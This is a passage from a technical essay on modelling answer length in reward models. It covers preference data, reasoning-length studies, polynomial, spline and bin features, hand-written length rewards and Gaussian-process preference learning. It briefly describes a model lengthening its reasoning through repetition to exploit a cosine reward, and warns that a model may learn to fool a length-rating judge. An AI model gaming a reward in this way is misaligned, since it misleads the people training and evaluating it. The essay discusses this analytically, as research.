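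A peak in raw length works fine for ranking answers that resemble the ones people compared, because the short answers among those do leave things out. But a language model trained against the reward can pad an answer from 50 tokens to 200 and still not mention the button. So it is worth doing both experiments, one with natural answers and one with content held fixed.

Differences in difficulty between prompts can hide a peak. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so difficulty cancels out within the pair, but it matters when a developer plots pairs from many prompts together. Suppose the best lengths range from 100 to 1,000 tokens, and a language model writes answers that are close to the best length for each question but sometimes a little short or long. Most midpoint groups will then mix pairs of answers that are too short for their question with pairs that are too long, so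 the pooled share will be close to 50% almost everywhere, even though every question has a peak.

The opposite error is also possible. If the short answers come mostly from questions on which people want more detail, and the long ones from questions on which they want less, the pooled plot crosses 50% even though no single question has a peak. The remedy for both errors is to plot each question separately, or at least to measure midpoints relative to that question's average answer length.

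When researchers score answers one at a time, for instance as right or wrong, differences in question difficulty no longer cancel out. Say a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time with 100 tokens and 95% with 200, and hard ones 40% of the time with 400 tokens and 45% with 500. Extra length helps on both kinds of question, but the pooled figures, in order of length, are 90%, 95%, 40% and 45%, which looks like a peak at 200 tokens. This pattern is plausible, since *Fuel Gauge* (2026) found that several models that handle both images and text reason longer on questions they get wrong more often.

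### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate length from the properties that accompany it by treating an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

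They tested the split on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. Three copies of a GPT-4 answer pasted in a row, which triple its length without adding information, lost to the original more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When they asked GPT-4 for detailed answers, it chose these over its ordinary ones 66% of the time, but it chose concise ones only 16% of the time. Length therefore seems to help by adding information, and padding an answer without adding any makes it less likely to win.

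Their split doesn't by itself imply a peak, since information mass keeps growing with length. A peak can appear only if desirability starts to fall at some point, and one of their experiments suggests that it does. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five word ranges and compared each set with the ordinary answers, which average 364 words:

| Requested words | Actual average | Win rate against the ordinary answers |
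|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

Every set faces the same opponents here, so the win rate rises and falls directly with quality, and the results don't need to be grouped by midpoint. The win rate peaks at about 700 words. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at the end to lower desirability, such as reduced consistency.

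The design controls well for difficulty, because the same instructions appear at every length, but it doesn't hold content fixed. The drop of 4.2 points is also small. With 805 instructions, it is a little under two standard errors if we treat the two win rates as independent, so a plateau is possible. The GPT-4 judge may also have its own length bias.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

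Researchers have studied length far more thoroughly in reasoning, where the outcome is whether the final answer is right. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought, and these steps can run to thousands of tokens.

The most controlled recent evidence on trained models comes from Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained many copies of three small models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base) by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They trained some copies with no length penalty and others with one of three methods that favour shorter correct answers (RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO), at various strengths. They applied all three methods to the DeepSeek model but only ALP to the two Qwen models. They also trained the DeepSeek model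 on programming problems. The result was families of models that differ in average output length but share a starting point, training data and number of training steps.

On many combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The DeepSeek model showed this pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks and both programming benchmarks. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The best copy got 24.7% right using about 6,600 tokens, while the copy without a length penalty got 19.5% using over 12,000.

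Not every result shows a clear peak. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the benchmarks, both Qwen models kept improving over the whole range, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that even the longest outputs there were still short of the peak. On the other benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised copy, so the case for a peak in that model is weak.

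They also used the DeepSeek model to rule out two mundane explanations. The pattern remained when they compared copies after equal computing time instead of equal training steps, so the short-output copies did not do badly just because they had processed fewer tokens. It also remained when they doubled the answer limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the long-output copies were not simply reaching the limit.

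Difficulty cannot explain the result either, because every copy answers the same problems. But the penalty controls length only indirectly, and a stronger penalty also changes what a model learns. The curve therefore shows which penalty works best more directly than it shows the effect of extra tokens.

### The most common answer keeps improving

To examine why accuracy falls, Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 answers to each problem and looked at the most common one, the mode. *Mode accuracy*, the share of problems on which the mode is correct, kept rising with length even where the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell. *Mode leakage*, the average share of answers that differ from the mode, also rose at long lengths.

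An invented example shows how mode accuracy can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Suppose a model is tested on four problems. With short outputs, it gives the right answer 90% of the time on two of them and never on the other two, so its mode accuracy is 50% and its ordinary accuracy is 45%. With longer outputs, the right answer becomes the mode on a third problem, but the model gives the right answer only 55% of the time on each of the three. Mode accuracy rises to 75% because the model's most common answer is right on one more problem, while ordinary accuracy falls to 41% because the model is less consistent on the first two.

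For the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-1.7B, mode leakage was also high at short lengths, where the answers had not yet converged. Leakage was lowest near the lengths with the highest ordinary accuracy.

So no single length is best, even for accuracy. Someone who takes one answer from the model should prefer a medium length, but someone who takes 64 and goes with the majority would often do better with longer answers. A developer should measure a peak under the conditions in which people will use the model.

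### Too few steps and too many

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a different explanation, based on the number of reasoning steps. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances for something to go wrong. If a model misstates a step with probability σ and gets its answer wrong with probability E, the chance that all N steps go right is

[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]^N,

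where E falls as the steps get smaller. Take a sum with 12 additions, a σ of 2%, and an E of 0.5% times the square of the number of additions per step (again invented numbers). Doing everything in one step succeeds 27% of the time, six steps succeed 78% of the time, and twelve steps 74%.

To test this, they trained small GPT-2 models on long additions and used a control token to set how many additions to do per step. This let them vary the length of the solution while keeping the problem's difficulty fixed. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell, and the peak came at longer solutions for harder problems. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12, and 68% with 24. This is better causal evidence than comparing the lengths a model produces on its own, though additions are very different from ordinary questions.

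With larger models, they had to rely on natural variation in solution length. They sampled 60 solutions to each of 30 hard mathematics questions and found that the best number of steps was 14 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and only 4 for one with 72 billion. For the larger model, the best length beat the longest by as much as 40 percentage points. That figure probably overstates the gap slightly, because 60 solutions spread over many lengths leave only a few at each, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be high partly by chance.

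Pooling problems of different difficulty also complicates the test if the best length changes with difficulty. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) notes that AIME problems vary so much that no single length is best for the whole set. It finds no clear best length for the most difficult group, though reasoning for too long still hurts.

### Does length itself lower accuracy?

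Other researchers have compared several answers by one model to the same question, which removes differences between questions, but the results still vary. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that accuracy rises and then falls with length, as did *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) on AIME 2024, with lengths rescaled separately for each problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead reports that the shortest of a model's reasoning chains is usually the best, beating a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks. This can be consistent with a peak. If a model rarely writes a chain shorter than the best length, its shortest chain will win, just as the shorter answer wins in every router pair above 200 tokens.

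Comparing answers to the same question still leaves a confound. A model may make a mistake on one attempt but not another, write more while trying to correct it, and fail anyway, in which case the mistake caused the failure, not the length.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) addresses this by comparing pairs of solutions that answer the same question and follow the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In one model's raw samples, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, but the penalty for length almost disappeared once the plan was held fixed. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were only half a percentage point less accurate on a standard mathematics benchmark. A family of DeepSeek models did about 2 points better with longer solutions, and its winning solutions contained more checking of results.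 Restating and elaborating made no difference in any family.

In a separate experiment, they padded concise reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, whereas real reasoning of similar length raised it by 2 to 25 points.

A language model decided which solutions shared a plan, so the matching is imperfect, although a second, stronger model gave similar results. Fixing the plan may also remove part of the effect being measured, if extra length lowers accuracy by leading a model to change plans. The result is still good evidence that much of the apparent penalty for long reasoning comes from what the long attempts contain. The curves from the other studies show how accuracy varies with length, not the effect of adding tokens to a given solution.

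### What people prefer

None of this shows that people prefer medium-length answers. A model's accuracy can peak at 6,600 tokens of reasoning while its users want a two-line reply. Someone who asks a mathematics question may never read the thousands of tokens before the solution, but someone resetting a router reads all 200 tokens of the answer.

There is much less evidence about people's own preferences over length. Hu and colleagues also had 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models judge their AlpacaEval answers. These raters chose GPT-4's concise answers over its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, and its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were higher, at 16.0% and 65.8%, so the preference against concise answers was even stronger among the human raters. When the opposing answers were of similar length, the human figures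 moved closer to an even split, to 29.6% and 56.0%, which suggests that the difference in length accounts for only part of the preference.

These results show that the raters wanted more than the concise answers gave them. They don't show whether the preference has a peak, because the raters did not judge the five word-count ranges, and the "detailed" answers may still have been shorter than the best length. The raters were also reading in order to evaluate the answers, and they might have been less patient if their internet connection had been down.

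*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a peak in how well people judge answers, rather than in which answers they prefer. Its 24 participants read 15 AI explanations of between 42 and 150 words and decided whether each was correct. When the AI was wrong, participants noticed 54% of the time for medium-length explanations (95% interval 36% to 71%), 25% for short ones (13% to 42%) and 31% for long ones (17% to 49%). These intervals are wide and overlap. Only seven of the explanations contained errors, so each length category had just two or three questions that tested this, and a single unusually easy question could produce the peak.

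Even a solid result of this kind would only show what helps people perform, which isn't always what they prefer. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chen and colleagues of AI assistance with note-taking. People in that study preferred more help because it took less effort, but they scored better on a test after a moderate amount. A reward model fitted to their choices would have favoured more help than was best for their scores.

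## Adding features that let a linear model bend

Once there is good evidence for a peak, the simplest fix is to keep the weighted sum but include features that are curved or bent functions of length, so that the reward can rise and then fall as answers get longer. The loss remains convex, and a developer can still fit the reward by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

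### Length and squared length

The simplest such reward is w₁l + w₂l², which also served as a test for curvature. It peaks at l = −w₁/(2w₂) if w₂ is negative and has its minimum there if w₂ is positive.

Two win rates are enough to fit it to the router question. People choose the 200-token answer over the 100-token one 73% of the time, and the 300-token answer over the 200-token one 27% of the time. In log-odds these are +1 and −1. Length differs by 1 in both pairs (in hundreds of tokens), while squared length differs by 4 − 1 = 3 in the first and 9 − 4 = 5 in the second, so

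w₁ + 3w₂ = 1,
w₁ + 5w₂ = −1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₂ = −1, so w₁ = 4 and the peak is at 2, or 200 tokens. The fitted reward, 4l − l², is the true quality plus a constant.

The second feature must be the difference of the squares (3 and 5 here), which is easy to confuse with the square of the difference (1 for both pairs). The square of the difference is the same whichever answer comes first, so it can't help predict which one people choose.

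Length and squared length are also highly correlated (0.99 across 100, 200 and 300 tokens). Subtracting the average length before squaring removes the correlation without changing which curves the model can represent. Doing so matters if the fitting software penalises large weights, because shrinking the weights 4 and −1 by different proportions would move the peak.

Fitting a parabola to answers of 100 to 300 tokens also fixes the reward at every other length, though the comparisons provide little support for those values. If the developer instead uses the logarithm of length and its square, the reward still has two weights (3.91 and −3.56) and matches both win rates exactly, but it peaks at 173 tokens. It puts a 600-token answer 5.4 points below a 200-token one, while the parabola puts it 16 points below. To choose between the two rewards, the developer could have people compare 50-token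 answers with 200-token ones. The parabola predicts that 90% of people will choose the longer answer, and the logarithmic version predicts 99.6%.

### Distance from a target

A developer who already knows the best length can make the distance from it a feature:

r = −w × |l − t|.

The target t is fixed in advance, so there is only one weight to fit. The reward peaks at t and falls in a straight line on each side, without limit. For the router question with a target of 200 tokens, w = 1 reproduces all three win rates among answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens.

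With a target of 300 tokens, the same data give a weight of zero. All three answers are at or below that target, so the feature rises by the same amount from 100 to 200 tokens as from 200 to 300, just as raw length does. A weight near zero on a distance feature can therefore mean that the target is wrong rather than that people are indifferent to length.

The developer can also estimate the target t from the data. With squared distance, an ordinary linear fit on l and l² is enough, because −w(l − t)² expands to a combination of the two plus a constant. Absolute distance doesn't expand this way, so the developer has to try several targets and keep the one with the lowest loss.

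### Bins

A linear model can also divide lengths into ranges and give each range its own weight. Only the differences between weights matter, so one weight can be fixed at zero, and three ranges leave two weights to fit. With edges at 150 and 250 tokens, the router data give weights of −1, 0 and −1.

Bins can represent any shape, including a plateau or two separate peaks, but only coarsely. The reward gives 160-token and 240-token answers the same score, then drops by a full point between 249 and 251 tokens. It predicts that 73% of people would choose the 249-token answer over the 251-token one, when the true figure is 50.5%.

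The top bin has no upper edge, so a 600-token answer gets the same score as a 300-token one. Giving the long answers their own bin without collecting comparisons for it would be worse, because software that shrinks weights toward zero would leave that bin's weight at zero, which in this example is the same score as the best length.

### Splines

A spline joins simple pieces at chosen points called knots. In the simplest kind the pieces are straight lines, and each knot k contributes the feature max(0, l − k), which is zero up to the knot and then rises steadily. With one knot at 200 tokens,

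r = w₁l + w₂ × max(0, l − 2).

The slope is w₁ before the knot and w₁ + w₂ after it. Fitting the router data gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, which is the same tent as before, but the two slopes no longer have to be equal and opposite. For users who skim everything after 200 tokens, the fit gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2, so the reward rises and then stays flat. A quadratic reward fitted to the same users had a false peak at 281 tokens.

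A straight-line spline can peak only at a knot, so a developer who doesn't know the best length needs several knots, and each adds a weight. A cubic spline is a smooth curve and can peak between knots. Beyond the last knot, a plain cubic spline can rise or fall steeply, so a natural cubic spline, which continues as a straight line, is safer.

If a few noisy comparisons of long answers give that final line a positive slope, the reward again rises without limit as answers get longer, and training will push answers toward those lengths. The developer can prevent this by requiring the last slope to be zero or negative, and the fitting problem stays convex.

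### The same data, five rewards

All five rewards below perfectly predict every win rate among answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The last column gives the average true quality after training with β = 0.1, starting from the same reference model as before (mean length 150 tokens, standard deviation 50).

| Features | Weights to fit | Peak | Score at 600 tokens relative to 200 | Quality after training |
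|---|---|---|---|---|
| l, l² | 2 | 200, from the data | −16 | −0.05 |
| log l, (log l)² | 2 | 173, from the data | −5.4 | −0.11 |
| Distance from 200 | 1 | 200, chosen by hand | −4 | −0.02 |
| Three bins | 2 | 150 to 250, edges chosen by hand | −1 | −0.08 |
| l, one knot at 200 | 2 | 200, knot chosen by hand | −4 | −0.02 |

With a linear reward, the same training gave a quality of −20.5. The differences between these rewards are trivial by comparison, even though their scores for a 600-token answer differ by 15 points. Their most important shared property is that each one rises toward the best length from both sides. The tent does even better than the true quality function because it is steeper near the peak, but this depends on someone having guessed 200 correctly.

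### Three models from market research

Marketing researchers were choosing between these shapes in the 1970s. In conjoint analysis, people judge whole products, such as a car with a given price and boot size, and the researcher estimates how much each attribute contributed. Green and Srinivasan, in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), restate the three models from their 1978 review of the field. The vector model is linear in each attribute. The ideal-point model adds a squared term. The part-worth model estimates a separate value at each level of an attribute and joins the values with straight lines, so it is a spline with a knot at every level. Researchers can also use different models for different attributes, such as a linear one for price and a quadratic one for sweetness.

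The flexible models often need more data than researchers collect. According to a survey that Green and Srinivasan cite, the average commercial study had each person judge 16 products that varied on eight attributes, with three levels each. A part-worth model of such a study needs 16 weights and a constant, which is one more number than there are judgements. They recommend the other two models as a remedy, but with three levels the ideal-point model also needs two weights per attribute, so only the vector model would save anything. (Studies are this small partly because researchers usually fit each person separately, since ideal points differ between people.)

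To choose a model they recommend estimating its prediction error, as a share of the variance in people's judgements:

(R²_g − R²_m) + (1 − R²_g)(1 + k/n).

R²_g and R²_m are the shares of variance explained by the most general model and by the candidate, both adjusted for the number of parameters, k is the number of parameters in the candidate, and n is the number of products judged. The first term is the error from too rigid a shape, and the second includes the error from estimating more parameters. Suppose the part-worth model has 17 parameters and explains 80% of the variance, while the vector model has 9 and explains 74%. With 20 products, the vector model has the lower expected error (0.35 against 0.37). With 32, the part-worth model does (0.31 against 0.32).

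This rule is more lenient than a significance test. For pairwise comparisons, the closest standard equivalent is Akaike's criterion, which keeps an extra weight if twice the reduction in total loss exceeds 2, rather than the 3.84 that the significance test required for a squared term. A developer who mainly wants good predictions can reasonably keep a squared term that narrowly fails the significance test.

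Annotators who see the same answer at seven lengths might give length more weight than they otherwise would. When conjoint researchers added two intermediate prices to the three in a study, without changing the highest or lowest, the relative importance of price rose by seven percentage points. Green and Srinivasan suggest that people may pay more attention to an attribute that takes more values, though they consider the cause unsettled.

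### A driving reward with built-in peaks

Robotics has an example of peaks that come from the features. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned how a simulated car should drive by asking people to choose between pairs of short trajectories. Their reward is linear in a handful of features, but it can represent a preferred speed because one feature is (v − v_max)², the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit. Position in the lane enters as a bump of the form exp(−c × d²), where d is the distance from the middle of the lane.

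With a negative weight on the speed feature and a positive one on the lane feature, the best speed is the limit and the best position is the middle of the lane. People's choices determine how much each feature matters, but they can't move either peak. If passengers like to drive 10 km/h below the limit, no weight on the speed feature can represent that. Adding plain speed as another feature would fix this, since the two speed features together can produce a parabola with its peak at any speed.

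The designers' assumption is sensible for most driving, and with it the model requires far fewer comparisons. Still, someone who concludes from the finished reward that "people prefer to drive at the speed limit" would be reporting a decision the designers made before anyone answered a question.

### Length rewards written by hand

Developers of reasoning models also often write the length part of the reward by hand. They don't need a reward model to judge quality on mathematics problems, because a program can check whether the final answer is right. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) describes the usual principle as rewarding short, correct answers more and penalising long or wrong ones. Four recent designs use considerably different shapes for the length reward.

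Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add a request such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem and train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the reward

r = C − 0.0003 × |n − t|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length in tokens and t is the requested length. This is a tent around t. Going 1,000 tokens over costs 0.3, so it pays only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points.

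On mathematics benchmarks, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average, and the typical error on a single answer (the root mean square) was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced this error to 10%. On tasks unlike the training data, the average length was off by 20% to 40%. Accuracy was about 1% lower than for the same model trained without length control. Accuracy kept rising with length up to 3,600 tokens, the longest length tested, so this reward peaks at the length the user requested, not the length at which the model is most accurate.

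A second version, L1-Max, is for users who only want to set a maximum length. Its reward is C × clip(α(t − n) + 0.5, 0, 1), where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. This reward has no peak in length, since a correct answer never earns less for being shorter. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model without length control. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another model with both rewards, first the exact version for about 300 steps and then the maximum version for about 100.

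The cosine reward of Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, uses one curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Both have the form

r = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πn/L)),

where L is the maximum length, r₀ is the reward at zero length and r_L is the reward at the maximum. (The printed formula has r₀ and r_L the wrong way round for these definitions.) In most of their experiments, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones, so a model that is going to be wrong should at least think for longer. An answer that hits the limit gets −10.

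Neither curve has a peak. Suppose a model's chance p of answering correctly doesn't depend on length. The expected reward then rises with length whenever 10(1 − p) is greater than p, or when p is below 91%. On those questions, the best strategy is to write until just before the limit. This may explain why Yeo and colleagues found that, later in training, the reward increased length more when accuracy was low and the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty for repeated phrases made the reasoning shorter and improved accuracy. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that answers also grew gradually longer when its developers trained a medical model with the cosine reward.

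The cosine reward still improved on rewarding correctness alone. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the reasoning of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and their training accuracy fell to nearly zero. With the cosine reward, the larger model's reasoning length and accuracy were more stable, and it did better on the test benchmarks.

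Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, start from the idea of a best length. They sampled 200 answers per question from a 14-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy rose and then fell with length. They also prove that if accuracy is a concave function of length (one that curves downward everywhere), its average is highest when every answer has the best length. Their method, Difficulty-Differentiated Policy Optimization (DDPO), calls a question easy if the share p of sampled answers that are correct is at least θ, which is 0.4 in the main experiment. The rewards are

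easy questions: r = C − p × (n − μ)/n_max, if n is at or above a lower bound,
hard questions: r = C + (θ − p) × (n − μ)/n_max, if n is at or below an upper bound,

and r = C beyond those bounds. The reference μ is the average length of correct answers to equally difficult questions, and they use it as an estimate of the best length. (If no answer is correct, they replace μ with zero.)

This reward doesn't peak at μ. For answers of equal correctness, it keeps rising as answers to easy questions get shorter, until they reach the lower bound, and as answers to hard questions get longer, until they reach the upper bound. Training uses GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question, so subtracting the same μ from all of them changes nothing unless some are beyond a bound. Introducing μ without the bounds should therefore have no effect, and the rise in average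 accuracy from 65.0% to 65.5% when this was tried is probably just variation between training runs. Adding the lower bound then raised accuracy to 66.0%, and adding the upper bound raised it to 67.3%.

The full method reached an average accuracy of 67.3% with 5,560 tokens, compared with 65.5% and 6,324 tokens for plain GRPO and 66.7% and 6,357 tokens for L1.

The simplest design is truncation, which sets the reward to C up to a length limit and to 0 beyond it. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 4,000 tokens. Applied to DeepSeek-R1-7B, this reduced the average length from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose on all five mathematics benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 4.1 percentage points.

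| Reward | Shape for a correct answer | Effect on length | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, exact version | tent around the requested length | average within 3% of the request in mathematics | about 1% lower |
| Cosine | falls from 2 to 1, then drops to −10 at the limit | stops growing into the limit | higher and more stable |
| DDPO | slopes up to a bound, then drops | 12% shorter | 1.9 points higher |
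| Truncation (DLER) | flat, then drops to 0 at the limit | 69% shorter | 0.2 to 4.1 points higher |

The rows have different starting models and baselines, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

### Optimiser or shape?

The results with truncation challenge the emphasis on the shape of a reward. Earlier attempts at truncation had reduced accuracy, so researchers designed more elaborate penalties. Liu and colleagues argue that the accuracy loss came from the training rather than the penalty.

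They identify three faults. Cutting off long answers makes the rewards noisy, and GRPO handles this badly because it rescales rewards separately for each question. They rescale over the whole batch instead. GRPO also limits updates on unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so they loosen the limit. And at the start of training, for about half of the questions, all 16 sampled answers received zero reward, which left nothing to learn from. They replace such questions, and those where every answer receives full reward, with new ones. With these changes, they tried other penalties, including L1-Max and a version of the cosine reward. These gave different compromises between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than truncation on both.

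There is good evidence that bad training caused much of the earlier loss, but it is less clear that the loss always disappears. The model after training had received reinforcement learning that the original had not, so some of the gain in accuracy may be unrelated to length. On another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, although it rose slightly on three other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues blame the public training data for the drop, and they recovered the lost accuracy by adding only a quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model.

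Even if they are right, the shape of the reward still matters, because different penalties led to different answer lengths. A better optimiser gets more accuracy out of 2,400 tokens, but the developer still has to find out whether users want 2,400 tokens or 5,000.

Truncation also works here only because a program checks the answers. Reasoning that is too short usually leads to a wrong answer, which gets no reward. The reward therefore peaks between lengths that are too short to get the answer right and lengths that exceed the limit. No program checks answers to the router question, so if every answer under 250 tokens got 1 point, the 50-token answer that leaves out the button would score as well as the 200-token one.

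And when the reward is wrong, better optimisation does more damage, as it did with the linear reward for the router question.

### Judging whether the length is suitable

The developer can also avoid choosing a curve by asking a person or a language model to rate how well an answer's length suits its question, say from 0 to 4, and using the rating as a feature. A more suitable length is always better, so the preference is monotone in this feature and a single positive weight is enough. The highest rating can go to a one-word answer for a yes-or-no question and to a 200-token answer for the router question.

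HelpSteer2's verbosity rating is similar but not identical. On that scale 2 means average length, so a developer could replace the term −0.4 × verbosity with −0.4 × |verbosity − 2|. In the earlier example with invented ratings, this change raises the 200-token answer's lead over the 50-token one from 2.1 points to 3.7 and leaves its lead over the 600-token one at 1.45. But it would take 0.8 points from the one-word "No" that annotators should prefer under the guidelines. A suitability rating avoids this penalty because the judge takes the question into account.

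The drawback is that the judge's ratings now determine where the peak falls. If the judge rates router answers highest at 300 tokens, the reward will favour 300, and the users' comparisons can change only the weight on the judge's rating. This is the wrong-target problem again, and language models may be prone to it, since GPT-4 favoured detailed answers slightly more than the human raters did in experiments by Hu and colleagues. A language model trained against the rating may also learn to write answers that the judge wrongly rates as the right length.

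The developer can at least check the judge against people's choices by fitting a reward on the suitability rating, length and squared length. If the judge's ratings capture what people want, the two length weights should be close to zero. If squared length has a clearly negative weight, people penalise extreme lengths more than the ratings account for.

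## Learning the shape of the reward from data

A developer who adds squared length, bins or a spline to a linear reward chooses the possible shapes before fitting the model. With Gaussian processes and neural networks, the data determine much more of the shape. Both can learn that quality rises with length and then falls. They can also learn that the effect of one feature depends on another, which a sum of separate curves for each feature cannot represent. Both still rely on assumptions, which matter most for answers unlike the ones people compared.

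### A prior over reward curves

A Gaussian process treats the whole reward curve as unknown and starts from a probability distribution over possible curves, called the prior. Under this prior, the rewards at any list of lengths follow a joint normal distribution. The developer therefore has to specify only the average reward at each length, usually zero, and the covariance between the rewards at any two lengths. The function that gives this covariance is the kernel. With l in hundreds of tokens, a common choice is

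k(l, l′) = s² × exp(−(l − l′)² / 2),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward at any single length. The rewards of two answers have a correlation of 0.88 if their lengths differ by 50 tokens, 0.61 if they differ by 100, 0.14 if they differ by 200, and 0.01 if they differ by 300. So if people like a 200-token answer, the model will expect them to like a 210-token one almost as much, but it will have learned practically nothing about a 600-token one.

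This kernel favours smooth curves but doesn't favour rising curves over falling ones, or either over peaked ones. The distance over which the correlation fades (here about 100 tokens) is still an assumption, which a developer can set by hand or estimate.

### From comparisons to a posterior

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, combine such a prior with pairwise comparisons. They assume that people choose according to the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with the similarly shaped cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying the prior probability of each curve by the probability of the recorded choices under that curve gives the posterior, the distribution over curves given the data.

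The exact posterior has no convenient formula, so they use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable rewards f for the compared items by maximising

log P(choices | f) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where K is the matrix of prior covariances between those items. The first term favours rewards that predict people's choices, and the second penalises rewards that are large or change abruptly between similar items. They then replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred on this solution, and take its spread from the curvature of the expression there. A flat maximum means that many other curves fit nearly as well, so the spread is large.

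Suppose a developer has 20 comparisons of each pair among router answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, with the recorded shares equal to the true ones. With s = 2 and the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the probit, the posterior mean looks like this:

| Length in tokens | Posterior mean | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.36 | −2.25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −1 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.10 | −1 |
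| 400 | −0.45 | −4 |
| 500 | −0.15 | −9 |
| 600 | −0.01 | −16 |

Only differences within a column matter. The curve peaks at 200 tokens, although nobody supplied a target length, a knot or a squared term. The reward for the 200-token answer is 0.92 higher than for the other two, slightly less than the true difference of 1, because the prior pulls all the rewards towards zero.

Past 400 tokens, the mean rises back to zero. The model therefore scores a 600-token answer above a 400-token one, although no comparison supports this. The posterior also measures the uncertainty in these scores. The 200-token answer scores 0.92 above the 300-token one, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the difference, and 1.03 above the 600-token one, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A developer who uses only the mean ignores this uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each score would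 penalise unfamiliar lengths.

Since comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward, Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward of one arbitrary item at zero. This does not restrict the reward function itself, but with a zero-mean prior it affects predictions far from the data, because those also return to zero. If the developer in the router example fixes the 200-token answer at zero, the 300-token answer scores −0.87 and the 600-token answer scores −0.02, almost the same as the 200-token answer, which is the best length. Fixing an empty answer at zero would be safer, since very long answers would then score about the same as an empty one.

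### Choosing the next comparison

The posterior can also help decide what to ask next. Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair with the highest information gain:

gain = H(choice) − average of H(choice | curve),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about which item the person will choose, measured in bits. The average runs over the curves in the posterior.

In a simple example, only two curves remain possible, and they are equally likely. One is the true quality curve from the router question, and the other is a straight line that rises by 2 points per 100 tokens. Under both, 88% of people will choose a 150-token answer over a 50-token one. The entropy is 0.53 bits whether or not one knows the curve, so the gain is zero. Between 250 and 350 tokens, 12% will choose the longer answer under the true curve and 88% under the straight line. These average to 50%, so the entropy is 1 bit before one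 knows the curve and 0.53 bits after, a gain of 0.47 bits.

Asking about the pair with the least predictable outcome would not work as well, because people may split evenly on that pair under every curve that is still plausible. In the extreme case, where an answer is compared with itself, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit but the information gain is zero.

### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

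Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with people, using a version of mini-golf. A robot arm could hit a ball towards eight targets, and each user had given every target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of the shot. It had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and had to learn a reward as a function of speed and angle from comparisons between pairs of shots.

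The linear baseline was a weighted sum of speed and angle. Its highest score always falls at the edge of what the robot can do, so, as with answer length, it cannot rank a target near the middle highest.

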